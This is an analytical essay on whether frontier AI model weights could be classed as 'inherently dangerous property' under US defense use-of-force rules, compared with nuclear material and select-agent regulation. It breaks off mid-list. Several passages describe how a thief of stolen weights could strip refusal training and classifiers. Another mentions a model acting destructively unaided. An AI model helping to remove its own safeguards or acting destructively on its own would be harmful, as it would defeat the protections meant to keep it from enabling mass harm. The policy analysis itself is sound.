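# Capability Thresholds and the Idea of Frontier Model Weights as "Inherently Dangerous Property"

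## What "inherently dangerous property" means in US defense rules, and what model weights are

"Inherently dangerous property" is a legal class in the US military's rules on the use of force. Guards working under those rules may use deadly force to stop someone from stealing or sabotaging anything in the class, such as explosives, dangerous pathogens or the raw material of nuclear weapons. A newer question is whether the class could also include the weights of a frontier AI model, meaning one of the most capable models of its time. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model, given enough computing hardware and the right software. The argument for treating them as dangerous rests on what the model could help a thief do, such as make a biological weapon or break into the computers that run a power grid, or on what it could do with nobody directing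 it.

The rule is in DoD Directive 5210.56, *Arming and the Use of Force* (2016), which governs who in the Department of Defense may carry a gun on duty and when they may fire it. The department last changed the directive in 2020, and only administratively. The directive defines deadly force as force that is likely to kill or seriously injure, or that the person using it should know carries a substantial risk of doing so. Preventing "the actual theft or sabotage of inherently dangerous property" is one of the circumstances that can justify it. The glossary defines such property as property that, in the hands of an unauthorized person, "would create an imminent threat of death or serious bodily harm". ("Imminent" is defined separately, more by certainty than by a fixed period of time.) The glossary's expressly open-ended list of examples includes arms and ammunition, explosives, rockets and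 portable missiles, chemical agents, select agents and special nuclear material. Select agents are pathogens and toxins whose possession the US government regulates because of the harm they could cause, and special nuclear material means plutonium, uranium-233 and enriched uranium.

The directive protects two other classes of property with deadly force, and the three are easy to run together.

| Class | Who decides | What the decision-maker must find | What guards may use deadly force to prevent | Examples in the directive |
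|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inherently dangerous property | The on-scene commander | In unauthorized hands, it would create an imminent threat of death or serious bodily harm | Actual theft or sabotage | Missiles, arms, explosives, chemical agents, select agents, special nuclear material |
| Assets vital to national security | The President | Theft or sabotage would put a national defense mission in serious jeopardy and people in imminent danger of death or serious injury | Actual theft or sabotage | Nuclear weapons, nuclear command and control facilities, special nuclear material, restricted areas that hold sensitive codes or special access programs |
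| National critical infrastructure | The President | It is vital to public health or safety, and damage to it would create an imminent threat of death or serious bodily harm | Sabotage or destruction | Public utilities and similar infrastructure |

Special nuclear material appears in two rows, so the classes overlap. The infrastructure row omits theft, which makes sense because a water system can't readily be stolen. The vital-assets row already includes some information, such as codes and secret programs, although the President designates the restricted area that contains them, not the information itself.

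The biggest practical difference is who decides what belongs in each category. Only the President can designate vital assets and critical infrastructure, which means officially placing an item in one of those legal classes. A local commander can decide that property is inherently dangerous. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Arming of Law Enforcement and Security Personnel and the Use of Force* (2013), an order written under the directive's 2011 predecessor, told commanders to classify such property specifically and in writing. Still, this is a low level of authority for such an important decision, and a commander who knows what grenades do may have no way of judging what a language model does.

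### Why the label matters

These rules ordinarily do not allow deadly force solely to protect property. Deadly force requires a reasonable belief that its target poses an imminent threat of death or serious bodily harm to someone, unless one of the directive's listed circumstances applies. If a man is wrecking an ordinary storage building on a base and threatening no one, a guard may use force to stop him, but not deadly force.

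Inherently dangerous property is one of the exceptions. The paragraphs on self-defense and the defense of others require the guard to have probable cause to believe that this particular person threatens life, but the paragraph on inherently dangerous property does not. Someone has already judged that the property would threaten life in the wrong hands, and that judgment replaces evidence about the thief's intentions. The thief may be unarmed, or may be stealing to order without knowing what he is taking. Classifying property accurately is therefore very important morally, because an error can get someone killed for an ordinary theft.

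The label still does not allow a guard to shoot on sight. Any use of force must be reasonable under the "objective reasonableness" standard that the US Supreme Court set out in *Graham v. Connor*. Guards must use lesser force if it could reasonably be expected to work without unreasonably increasing the danger, and they must give a spoken warning first if the situation permits. The heads of the department's component organizations can tighten these rules.

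The directive covers the armed services and the rest of the Department of Defense, including civilian employees, as well as contractors whose DoD contracts require them to carry a firearm. It does not cover troops in military operations under rules of engagement, National Guard members on state duty, or guards whom an AI company hires to watch its own data center. If a company guard shoots a burglar, the law that applies is mainly state law on self-defense and the defense of property, even if a Pentagon commander would consider the stolen property inherently dangerous.

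This limits what the label could do for AI. Today's frontier weights belong mostly to private companies, and calling them inherently dangerous would change nothing at a company's site unless DoD personnel or armed DoD contractors were guarding it. The directive could apply if the department held a copy of a model on one of its own sites or took over guarding a company's site. Both are plausible. The Pentagon announced deals with four frontier AI developers in 2025, for as much as $200 million each, and with eight companies in May 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security*. The President's power to designate vital assets expressly extends to property the department does not own, but a designation would also apply only to the department's own armed people.

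### What weights are, and what a thief gets

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, consists of a mathematical structure, called the architecture, and an enormous quantity of numbers that fill it in, called the weights. Training starts with weights that are close to random and repeatedly adjusts them so that the model gets better at predicting its training data. When someone runs the finished model, a computer splits the input text into short pieces called tokens, converts them to numbers, and uses the weights to predict the next token. It then repeats this for the token after that. Everything the model can do, from writing a sonnet to finding a flaw in a piece of software, comes from this calculation, and no separate part of the file contains the dangerous knowledge.

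Training a model costs far more than running it. RAND (2024), a nonprofit research organization that studied how to protect weights from theft, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It used an estimate of less than half a cent per thousand tokens for running a model. These figures are old, but the gap between them matters because someone who steals the weights gets the product of the data collection, research and months of computing without doing any of that work.

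According to RAND, someone who steals a model's weights needs only two other things to use them, the computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights because an engineer can memorize it, and a thief may be able to infer it from the weights themselves. The weights are much larger. RAND put GPT-4's at terabytes, roughly what a few consumer hard drives hold, and thought this size helped defenders by making copying easier to notice or block. A leak can't be reversed, and by RAND's count at least one of the most capable models of the time, and arguably two, had already leaked. The press reports it relied on concerned a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Both developers kept their own copies, because stealing weights, unlike stealing a missile, means copying them.

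A customer of an AI company never touches the weights. He sends a request to the company's servers and gets an answer back, and between him and the model stand the company's safeguards, which come in three main kinds:

- Refusal training is extra training that teaches the model to decline certain requests. Its effects are in the weights, so the thief does get them, but he can train the model further until it stops refusing.
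- Classifiers are separate programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. They run alongside the model on the company's machines, and a thief can simply leave them out.
- Access limits include identity checks, monitoring and the power to ban an account. They mean nothing to a man running the model on his own hardware.

This is why RAND could describe abuse of a stolen model "without restrictions or monitoring" as entirely feasible. It also means that tests of the product a company sells can badly understate what a thief would have, so the relevant test is of the model with its safeguards removed.

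Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. Guarding one copy of a public file protects nobody, so any argument for armed protection has to be about models whose weights are still secret. Even those models are exposed to distillation, in which someone trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs to copy its behavior, and armed guards do nothing to prevent this. According to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, fear of distillation is part of why leading labs keep even their older models closed.

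### Capability as a reason for protection

Researchers judge how dangerous a model is mostly by its uplift, which is how much it increases a person's ability to cause harm beyond what their other tools allow. A model gives no uplift when it supplies a fact found in any microbiology textbook, but it gives some when it helps a person complete a laboratory procedure that they couldn't get to work using a search engine. A related measure, marginal risk, is the risk a model adds beyond what other available models and sources already allow. If a free open-weight model gives the same help as a secret one, the theft of the secret model adds little marginal risk, however alarming that help is.

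A capability threshold turns such judgments into a rule by stating a level of dangerous ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. In 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI published early frameworks that match the precautions a developer promises to take to what its model can do. RAND's researchers reasoned similarly about theft, saying that one reason to regard a model's weights as critical to secure is that the model's capabilities endanger public safety. They also called the assessment of such large-scale risks a nascent field.

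On its face, the directive does not rule out treating weights as inherently dangerous property on the basis of capability alone. Its list of examples is open, and its definition depends on consequences and does not require the property to be a weapon or even a physical object. But a thief needs little else to make the existing examples dangerous. A stolen rocket is a threat as soon as someone can aim it. Stolen weights require a good deal of hardware and a person with a harmful purpose, and a biological attack also requires a laboratory and materials, though a model that could act destructively on its own would need less. A capability threshold also triggers stronger security and more testing, and evidence that is good enough for that purpose may not be good enough to justify shooting someone.

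### Whether any US rule already covers weights

As of December 2026, no published US statute, executive order or defense authorization act appears to place model weights in any of the directive's three classes. The public might not know of a designation, since the directive does not require a commander or the President to publish one. The directive itself has not changed since 2020. *DoW Issuances*, the official list of directives under the Department of War's newer name, gives only the 2016 issue date and the 2020 change for 5210.56, although it records changes to other directives as late as June 2026.

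The nearest thing to a presidential decision is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reads the order as framing AI both as a strategic asset and as an emerging means of attack. Calling AI a "strategic asset" does not make it an "asset vital to national security", the directive's term of art, which requires a presidential finding about a defense mission and a threat to life. The order set up a voluntary framework in which developers may let the government examine "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets them. It expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing, as MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* noted. According to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), the administration had not released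 the framework as of October, so outsiders could not check which models count as covered.

The autumn's other measures are less closely related. On September 29, six technology companies signed a White House accord that commits them to internal controls and outside audits. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes those commitments as voluntary. An executive order issued the same day directs agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The order does not change any statute or impose obligations on private parties, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), but it starts work on a new statutory definition.

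Congress could still act through the defense authorization act, the yearly law that sets policy for the department. The fiscal year 2027 act was unfinished at the start of December. The House had passed its version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the two in October. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that lawmakers were still circulating language to attach to the final bill, but the AI provisions it described dealt with chip exports.

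Two bills come closer to the subject. S. 5601, which Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced on September 29, deals directly with stolen weights. It would require the Pentagon's largest AI contractors to report how they prevent the theft of models and weights, and to report anything that presents an acute national security risk within 72 hours. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes the bill's other main element as voluntary guidance. The American AI Security Act, introduced in the House on November 10, focuses on what models can do. It would require developers to let the National Security Agency examine covered models before release for abilities that could enable serious cyber threats or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. As reported, the two bills impose paperwork and review, and neither mentions armed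 protection. Both will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it passes them first.

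## The wording of the test applied to model weights

No published US rule settles whether model weights are inherently dangerous property, so the answer depends on how well they fit the definition. It covers property that would create an imminent threat of death or serious injury if an unauthorized person had it. Weights meet some parts of this definition with little difficulty. Most of the difficulty is in showing that they "would create" such a threat and that the threat would be "imminent".

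### Property in unauthorized hands

The Department of Defense's current directive does not define "property" or "theft". A drive with weights on it is plainly property, but it is less clear whether the weights themselves are, and US criminal law has treated similar cases inconsistently. In *United States v. Aleynikov* (2012), a federal appeals court reversed the conviction of a Goldman Sachs programmer who had uploaded the bank's trading code to a server in Germany, partly because it found that code without a physical form was not "goods" under the stolen-property statute. Under the Economic Espionage Act, however, copying a trade secret without authorization can count as stealing it. A military lawyer could probably get around this problem, because someone who carries a drive out of a building is taking a physical object.

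Copying causes a more practical problem. A guard may use deadly force only to prevent an actual theft, and it is hard to say when the theft of a file is over. A man who steals a rocket is still stealing it while he runs for the gate, and stopping him gets the rocket back. Stopping a man who has copied weights onto a drive also works if the drive holds the only stolen copy. But if he has already sent the file over the network, shooting him doesn't prevent the theft, and a guard who finds him at a keyboard can't tell whether he has sent it.

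The rule also covers sabotage, which suits explosives better than weights. Someone who blows up an ammunition dump can kill people nearby, but someone who wipes a drive full of weights removes whatever danger that copy posed. The owner might lose a fortune without anybody being at risk. (Secretly altering a model that the military relies on could be different.)

In the definition, "unauthorized individual" refers to any unauthorized person, not a particular thief. Almost any adult could kill with a rocket launcher, so it hardly matters which person one imagines. But the same file of weights could be useless to one thief and a serious weapon for another. Whoever classifies weights has to decide which thief to assume, and the directive provides no guidance on this.

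### How "potential danger" became "imminent threat"

An earlier edition of the same directive, the Department of Defense's *Use of Deadly Force and the Carrying of Firearms by DoD Personnel* (1992), had a looser definition. It required only that the property "present a substantial potential danger of death or serious bodily harm to others" in unauthorized hands.

The stricter wording was in place by June 2005, when the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued the Standing Rules for the Use of Force. These rules cover troops on domestic missions and guards at US bases everywhere, and they replaced the directive's own guidance on force. The Department of Defense (2023) released a partly censored copy under the Freedom of Information Act. The directive had one edition in between, the Department of Defense's *Use of Deadly Force and the Carrying of Firearms by DoD Personnel* (2001), but a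 standards catalogue lists it as an administrative reissuance, so the test probably did not change then. The directive itself included the "imminent threat" wording by the time of the Department of Defense's *Carrying of Firearms and the Use of Force by DoD Personnel* (2011), and the 2016 edition kept it.

| Document | Danger the property must pose | Meaning of "imminent" | Who classifies the property |
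|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 directive | A substantial potential danger of death or serious bodily harm to others | Not part of this test | Not specified |
| 2005 Standing Rules | An imminent threat of death or serious bodily harm | Not necessarily immediate; depends on all the facts known at the time | On-scene commander |
| 2011 directive | Same as 2005 | Same as 2005 | On-scene commander |
| 2016 directive | Same as 2005 | A level of certainty that something is ready to happen, tied more to circumstances than to a fixed time | On-scene commander |

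A potential danger may never cause harm, and "substantial" can describe either how likely a harm is or how bad it would be. A small chance of an enormous catastrophe could therefore reasonably count as a substantial potential danger, but it is much harder to call a small chance of anything an imminent threat. The change removed the wording most favorable to classifying weights as inherently dangerous. A commander now has to find that a stolen model would put people under imminent threat, whereas the 1992 test would have required him to find only that it might well help someone kill.

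The current wording also takes no account of scale. In 2011 the Department of Defense defined serious bodily harm as injury involving a substantial risk of death, extreme physical pain, lasting disfigurement, or the lasting loss of a limb, organ or mental faculty. One victim is enough, which is why a box of rifle ammunition can qualify. A model that could only be used to steal from bank accounts would not qualify, however many accounts were emptied. The huge death tolls people fear from AI exceed what the definition requires, but their size can't make up for doubt about whether anyone would be hurt.

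The new wording probably made little difference for ordinary weapons. The Department of Defense's 1992 examples, which ranged from missiles to special nuclear material, are all still on the list, and the 2011 edition added select agents. Someone who steals enriched uranium, a special nuclear material, can't kill many people with it until they have built some kind of weapon, which takes equipment, expertise and time. If an ingredient that far from a finished weapon can pose an imminent threat, "imminent" can't mean that harm must be moments away.

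The department gave no reason for the change in any of these documents, but it made a similar one to the rule on vital assets. In 1992 those were assets whose loss, damage or compromise would seriously jeopardize a defense mission. By 2005 the President had to designate them, and their theft or sabotage also had to create an imminent threat to life. Both changes seem intended to tie deadly force over property more closely to danger to people, which would fit constitutional law. The Domestic Operational Law Handbook's *Rules for the Use of Force for Federal Forces* (2011), written for military lawyers, explains that the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable seizures is the main limit on federal force at home. In *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985), the Supreme Court held that an officer who shoots a fleeing suspect needs probable cause to believe the suspect is dangerous.

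The rules on fleeing thieves also became narrower. In 1992 guards could use deadly force to arrest someone if they had probable cause to believe he had stolen inherently dangerous property. The Department of Defense now requires probable cause to believe that the suspect's offense involved inflicting or threatening serious physical injury, and that his escape would threaten DoD personnel or others in the vicinity. A thief driving away with stolen weights probably threatens nobody in the vicinity, so the guard would have to rely on the separate rule about preventing theft and argue that the theft was still in progress.

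The Department of Defense's 2005 rules also let a senior commander send troops after stolen dangerous property, provided the pursuit is immediate and unbroken and no police or security forces are reasonably available to recover it. Recovering a stolen rocket ends the danger from that rocket, but recovering a drive of model weights does so only if nobody has copied them.

### What "imminent" means

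In everyday English, something imminent is about to happen, but the Department of Defense defined "imminent" in the 2016 edition of its directive as "a level of certainty that something is ready to happen", and added that this is more likely tied to circumstances than to a fixed period. In its example, which involves a person rather than property, a man without a weapon in his hand may still pose an imminent danger if he is running to a place where the guard has reason to believe he can get one.

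This definition helps the argument for covering weights because delay alone does not rule out a threat. Suppose a terrorist group has a trained team, a laboratory and the necessary materials, and lacks only expert advice that a certain model could provide. If the group stole that model, the threat could be imminent even if the attack was months away. But the definition requires the harm to be certain rather than soon, and certainty is hard to establish when the harm depends on what an unknown person will manage to do with the model.

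The directive doesn't give a figure for how much certainty is enough. The Department of Defense came closest in 2011, when it defined a "reasonable" belief as one that the known facts would lead a reasonable person to consider "probably true", which suggests better than even odds. But it applied the phrase to what a guard believes on the scene, such as whether the box under a man's arm contains grenades, and not to the odds that the grenades would later kill someone. The 2016 edition dropped the phrase and refers only to *Graham v. Connor*.

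It is also unclear what has to be certain. It can't be that someone will be hurt, because arms are on the list and most stolen guns never kill anyone. A more sensible reading starts from the Department of Defense's 2005 rules, under which people may count as an imminent threat if they have the capability to kill or seriously injure and demonstrate the intent to do so. Dangerous property gives the thief the capability, and the law treats the theft as a good enough sign of intent. On this reading, the question for weights is whether they would make a hostile person able to kill or only somewhat closer to being able.

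### Seven cases, from a rocket launcher to a government's data centers

The words "would create" are also demanding. The thief must become a threat to life by having the property. It isn't enough that the property could contribute to a threat if he also acquired several other things.

A loaded rocket launcher satisfies every element of the test. A thief needs only a target to use it, and a guard who stops him takes a working weapon from someone who had no right to it.

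A vial of a select agent is a harder case, even though the directive lists it. The thief may have to keep the pathogen alive, grow more of it and find a way to infect people, and someone who knows no microbiology may infect only himself. If any element of the test fails here, it is usually imminence. For a few agents the harm element fails instead, because the government regulates them to protect crops or livestock. The foot-and-mouth disease virus, for instance, rarely makes people ill. The directive avoids these complications by naming select agents as a category, so nobody has to apply the test to each vial.

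The codes to a weapons store fail the "would create" part of the test because stealing them does not itself create the danger. Someone who steals the combination to an armory's lock still has to get past the guards, open the door and take a weapon before he becomes dangerous. The guards can also change the combination as soon as they learn of the theft, whereas stolen weights keep working for whoever has them. The directive lists "sensitive codes" among the assets that the President designates, which suggests that the department preferred to let him decide whether deadly force should protect secrets.

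A weapons manual also fails the "would create" part of the test, because instructions for making a nerve agent don't provide the chemicals, equipment or practical skill. The theft of a secret manual may still be a serious loss, but secrecy law covers that separately.

If a model only gives advice, its weights are much like a manual, although an unusually good one, because the model can answer follow-up questions, find the mistake in a failed procedure and adapt the instructions to the person's equipment. A model connected to software tools can also carry out some of the steps itself, which makes it more like a tool than a manual. The same file might therefore come closer to satisfying "would create" as a means of cyber attack than as a source of biological advice, because the thief would still have to do the laboratory work. The cyber case is also weak, however, because the path from a disabled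 computer to a death is usually indirect.

Encrypted weights are unusable to anyone who lacks the key, so they do not meet the "would create" part of the test as long as the key is safe. The Department of Defense's 1992 text gave "operable weapons" as an example of dangerous property, and an encrypted file is not operable without its key. If the thief or an accomplice has the key, the encryption makes no difference, so the key needs the most protection. Encrypting the stored file also leaves a gap, because a computer ordinarily has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and a server answering customers' questions will often have an unencrypted copy in its memory.

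Suppose the thief has unencrypted weights but only a laptop. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes a terabyte. High-end AI chips hold very roughly 80 to 300 gigabytes each, so he would need between four and thirteen of them just to hold the model in memory. He can't run it that evening, so the test's imminence requirement isn't met.

It only narrowly fails, however. Cloud companies rent out suitable machines by the hour, and the thief could also sell the file or post it online for people who already have the hardware. The directive lists arms and ammunition separately, so a rifle presumably qualifies even if the thief has no bullets. If the lack of bullets doesn't matter because they are easy to find, the lack of computing power may not matter either. Even with a rented server, though, the thief would need a plan, the skill to carry it out and, for a biological attack,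 a laboratory.

The last case is a government with large data centers, which could probably be running thousands of copies of the stolen model within days. It could almost certainly use the weights, but there is a good deal of doubt about whether this would put anyone's life in danger. The government might want them mainly to improve its own industry, armed forces or AI research. It may also have nuclear weapons and AI models nearly as good as the stolen one, in which case the theft would add little to its power to kill. If "imminent" refers to the likelihood of harm, this case does not meet the imminence requirement. If readiness to do harm is enough, as it seems to be for stolen rifles, the case meets the requirement only when the model can do something lethal that the government couldn't already do.

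A terrorist group may intend to kill but lack the skill, the laboratory and perhaps the hardware to run the model, while a hostile state may have all of these but little reason to attack. Whether weights meet the definition therefore depends largely on which thief we imagine. It seems fairest to imagine someone who might plausibly get past armed guards, along with anyone they would be likely to pass the file to, because the guards are there to prevent that kind of theft. The weights would then meet the definition only if the model supplied the last important thing that one of these people lacked.

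### Whether a commander could judge a file

The directive's on-scene commander can usually classify weapons by their appearance or markings, as with a crate of grenades. A file of weights looks like any other large file, and the commander couldn't work out from the numbers in it whether the model could help design a pathogen. The file's name and size wouldn't settle the matter either, since a developer may have several versions of a model of the same size but trained differently. Someone has to test the model with its safeguards removed, which an officer at the gate can't do.

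Guards would have the same trouble. The U.S. Marine Corps had a form that Marines could be asked to sign before carrying a gun, acknowledging the rules on deadly force. It gave explosives, weapons and ammunition as examples of inherently dangerous property. A guard can recognize all of these, at least when they are unpacked.

It can be unclear which property is "inherently dangerous" even when the property is ordinary weapons. The Domestic Operational Law Handbook describes command guidance on dangerous property as critical and gives the example of looters who steal small-arms ammunition. A soldier who shot one of them might be acting within a strict reading of the rules, even though his commander never wanted anyone killed over ammunition. Another commander might regard all crew-served weapons, which take more than one person to operate, as inherently dangerous but forget to tell his soldiers,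 who would then have to guess. With model weights, the commander would also have to guess whether they were inherently dangerous.

A written classification made in advance, like the one the Marine order required, would solve much of this problem. Specialists could test the model months earlier, and the guard would need to know only that a certain room or labeled drive was covered. To be worth relying on, the document would have to identify the exact version of the model and report its test results. It would also have to describe the assumed thief and what the model would give him that he couldn't get elsewhere.

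The classification should also have an expiration date. A well-maintained rocket launcher will be about as deadly in five years as it is now, but a model's marginal risk falls when someone releases an equally capable open-weight model. If nobody reviewed the classification, guards could be prepared to kill to protect a file even though anyone could download an equally capable model.

Classifying a room means the guard doesn't have to identify a file, and it resembles the way the directive treats sensitive codes. But an employee hurrying out with a drive might be carrying the weights, payroll records, or personal photographs, so the guard would still need good grounds for thinking that he was seeing an actual theft of the weights.

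An official classification would probably help a guard in court, because judges assess force by what a reasonable officer would have done with the facts known at the time. But if the specialists were wrong about the danger, a guard could act reasonably and still kill someone who had stolen nothing very dangerous. The people who wrote the classification might also be blamed. The Domestic Operational Law Handbook warns that planners who draft rules on force can be personally liable when a service member uses force unlawfully. It cites the 1992 standoff at Ruby Ridge, Idaho, where a supervisor had published unlawful guidance on shooting. That guidance became an issue when the state prosecuted a federal agent for killing a civilian, even though the agent had based his decision on the earlier, lawful rules.

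### Similar terms in tort law and munitions lists

Tort law, which decides who must pay for an injury, uses similar words for a different purpose. A person who carries on an "abnormally dangerous activity" is liable for the resulting harm even if they were careful. Blasting with explosives is the standard example. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law, the activity must create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. Because the doctrine concerns the owner's own activity, a court could decide that running a frontier model was abnormally dangerous and make the developer pay for an accident without deciding whether stolen weights would pose an imminent threat.

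The term "dangerous instrumentality" sounds closer because it refers to a thing rather than an activity. Courts have used the idea to demand special care from people who handle explosives, poisons and guns, and sometimes to make owners pay for harm that other people do with their property. Florida's courts have applied it to cars since 1920, so an owner who lends out a car there can be liable for the borrower's crash. Cars kill many people, but this does not give guards the right to shoot car thieves. Tort law can use a broad idea of danger because the result of a mistake is that the wrong person pays damages.

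The US Munitions List covers military goods and information that generally can't leave the country without a State Department license. It includes "technical data" as well as hardware, so weights would fit it more naturally than a class made up of rockets and explosives. But the government lists items mainly for the military or intelligence advantage they provide, which can have little to do with what a thief could do with them. The strongest types of body armor are on the list, although they are of little use as weapons. In 2020 the government moved most ordinary pistols and rifles from the list to the Commerce Department's export controls, but they are still "arms" under the directive.

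Adding model weights to the Munitions List would make it illegal to export them without permission, but would not settle whether a guard could shoot someone to stop a theft. Under the export rules, sending unclassified technical data abroad with strong end-to-end encryption has generally not counted as an export since 2020, provided that the sender meets certain conditions and nobody gives a foreign person the means to decrypt it.

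## How law decides that nuclear material, pathogens and weapons information are dangerous

The Pentagon's directive lists special nuclear material and select agents by name, so a commander guarding plutonium or plague bacteria doesn't need to work out how dangerous they are. Civilian law long ago defined what belongs in each class. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses private nuclear sites, sorts nuclear material by type and weight. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) keeps a list of pathogens and toxins. Information about nuclear weapons has no weight and is easy to copy, so Congress made the whole subject secret by statute.

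### Nuclear material: a formula and a scale

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235 (U-235), the form that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, and enrichment raises that share. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Physical Protection of Plants and Materials*, nuclear material is "strategic" if it is plutonium, uranium-233 (U-233), or U-235 in uranium enriched to 20 percent or more. The strictest rules begin at a "formula quantity", which means 5,000 grams or more of strategic material by this calculation:

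grams = (grams of U-235) + 2.5 × (grams of U-233 + grams of plutonium)

Suppose a site holds 2 kilograms of U-235 and 1 kilogram of plutonium. The formula gives 2,000 + 2.5 × 1,000 = 4,500 grams, which is below the threshold. With a third kilogram of U-235, the total is 3,000 + 2,500 = 5,500 grams, which is above it. Only the U-235 in uranium counts, so 10 kilograms of uranium enriched to 50 percent counts as 5 kilograms.

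The multiplier of 2.5 reflects how much less plutonium than uranium a bomb needs. Two kilograms of plutonium reaches the threshold without any uranium, and the NRC's plain-language list gives the same figure. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of U-235 in highly enriched uranium, as the rough amount from which someone might make a bomb. The US threshold is well below these amounts, presumably because a thief could steal from more than one place and because regulators wanted a margin for error about the true minimum.

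A formula quantity is also called Category I. The regulation defines two lower categories:

| Category | U-235 in uranium enriched to 20% or more | Plutonium or U-233 | U-235 in uranium enriched to between 10% and 20% | U-235 in uranium enriched to less than 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 5,000 g or more | 2,000 g or more | Never | Never |
| II | More than 1,000 g | More than 500 g | 10,000 g or more | Never |
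| III | More than 15 g | More than 15 g | More than 1,000 g | 10,000 g or more |

The lower categories use different formulas for mixtures. Category II uses a multiplier of 2 and a threshold of 1,000, so the site that scored 4,500 is in Category II.

The lines are sharp enough to produce odd results. Fifty kilograms of uranium enriched to 19.9 percent contains 9.95 kilograms of U-235 and is in Category III. Enriched to 20 percent, the same amount would contain 10 kilograms and be in Category I, with twice the formula quantity. No bomb designer would notice the difference, but anyone with a scale and the right instruments can tell which side of the line the material is on. The category doesn't depend on who might steal the material or why.

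### What nuclear status brings with it

Crossing a threshold brings duties and powers, most of which start far below a formula quantity. The Code of Federal Regulations requires licensed holders of as little as one gram to keep records and make reports. From Category III upward, they must tell the NRC about a theft or attempted theft within an hour of discovering it. The table lists all the duties and powers for private holders. Its last row comes instead from the Department of Energy (DOE), which runs the nuclear weapons plants and laboratories.

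| Consequence | Where it starts | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Possession license | Almost any amount | The holder needs the NRC's permission, with narrow exceptions |
| Export control | Almost any amount | The exporter needs a license, and normally the US must have a nuclear cooperation agreement with the receiving country |
| Criminal penalties | Almost any amount | Up to ten years in prison for willful unlicensed possession, and up to life if the offender meant to injure the United States or help a foreign nation |
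| Material accounting | One gram | Records and reports, with much stricter controls for larger amounts |
| Theft reports | Category III | Notice to the NRC within an hour |
| Vetted staff | Mainly Category I | People with access to the material need a government clearance |
| Armed guards against theft | Category I | A trained force that can resist a military-style assault |
| Lethal defense | Category II, at DOE sites | Guards may use deadly force to stop a theft |

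The Code of Federal Regulations requires a site with a formula quantity of strategic special nuclear material to plan for an assault by well-trained attackers "willing to kill or be killed", with silenced automatic weapons, explosives, boats, vehicle bombs and help from an insider. The regulations have also covered cyber attacks for years. The owner may apply for permission to give its guards machine guns, even where state law would forbid them.

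Some material is exempt from the strictest rules because it is hard to steal. The holder of strategic material doesn't have to meet most of the Category I requirements if the material can't readily be separated from other radioactive material and gives off more than 1 gray of radiation per hour at one meter. A few hours beside it could kill a thief. The regulation therefore takes some account of what a thief could do with the material, but it does so through a physical property that an inspector can measure.

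### Where deadly force begins

*Limited Arrest Authority and Use of Force by Protective Force Officers*, a federal regulation, lets DOE's guards use deadly force when it reasonably appears necessary to prevent the theft of special nuclear material from a place or shipment where "Category II or greater quantities are known or reasonably believed to be present" (10 CFR 1047.7). They may do this only in extreme necessity, when lesser means have failed or aren't reasonable, and they must give a warning first if they can.

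The threshold for using deadly force against a thief is therefore lower than the formula quantity. DOE's rule does not define Category II, and the department grades material with its own table, based partly on how easily someone could turn the material into a weapon. If the NRC's figures are a fair guide, a little over 500 grams of plutonium is enough, which as metal would fit in two tablespoons. The sites that scored 4,500 and 5,500 would both qualify.

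The category also depends on how much material is in the area, so a guard doesn't have to estimate how much a thief is carrying. The rule covers a man who leaves a plutonium vault with 20 grams in his pocket, because he is stealing from an area that holds a Category II quantity. This is probably the only practical arrangement, since a guard can't weigh the stolen material during a theft, but it means DOE accepts the risk of killing someone over an amount too small to make a bomb.

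The thief's intentions don't matter much because DOE considers the theft itself to pose a significant threat of death or serious bodily harm, according to a footnote to the same rule. DOE even lets guards use deadly force to catch a thief who has already escaped with the material, whereas the Pentagon's current directive requires evidence that a fleeing suspect has hurt or threatened someone.

Private companies that hold the same plutonium have had narrower guidance. In *Use of Deadly Force by Licensee Guards to Prevent Theft* (1988), NRC staff told companies with formula quantities that guards could use deadly force against an immediate threat of death or severe injury to themselves, others at the site or the public. The staff listed five qualifying situations, of which four involve a violent assault or visibly armed intruders and one involves people who place explosives near a vault and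 ignore warnings. The list doesn't include an unarmed employee smuggling out plutonium, so a guard who shot one would have to argue under the general standard that the theft immediately threatened the public with death or severe injury.

The US government has treated theft of the same nuclear material differently depending on who owns the facility. Under DOE's rules, the material's category is enough to establish that the theft is dangerous. Under the NRC's, a guard must still see danger in what is happening, although he needn't wait for the intruders to fire first. The private nuclear industry is the closer comparison for AI because private companies hold most frontier weights.

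### Pathogens and toxins: a list

Congress required the modern select agent list in 2002, after someone killed five people by mailing anthrax spores. As the Federal Select Agent Program's *Select Agents and Toxins* explains, HHS lists agents that threaten people, and the Department of Agriculture lists those that threaten animals and plants. The statute, the U.S. Code's *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins*, tells HHS to list every agent or toxin with "the potential to pose a severe threat to public health and safety". HHS must consider:

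- what exposure does to human health;
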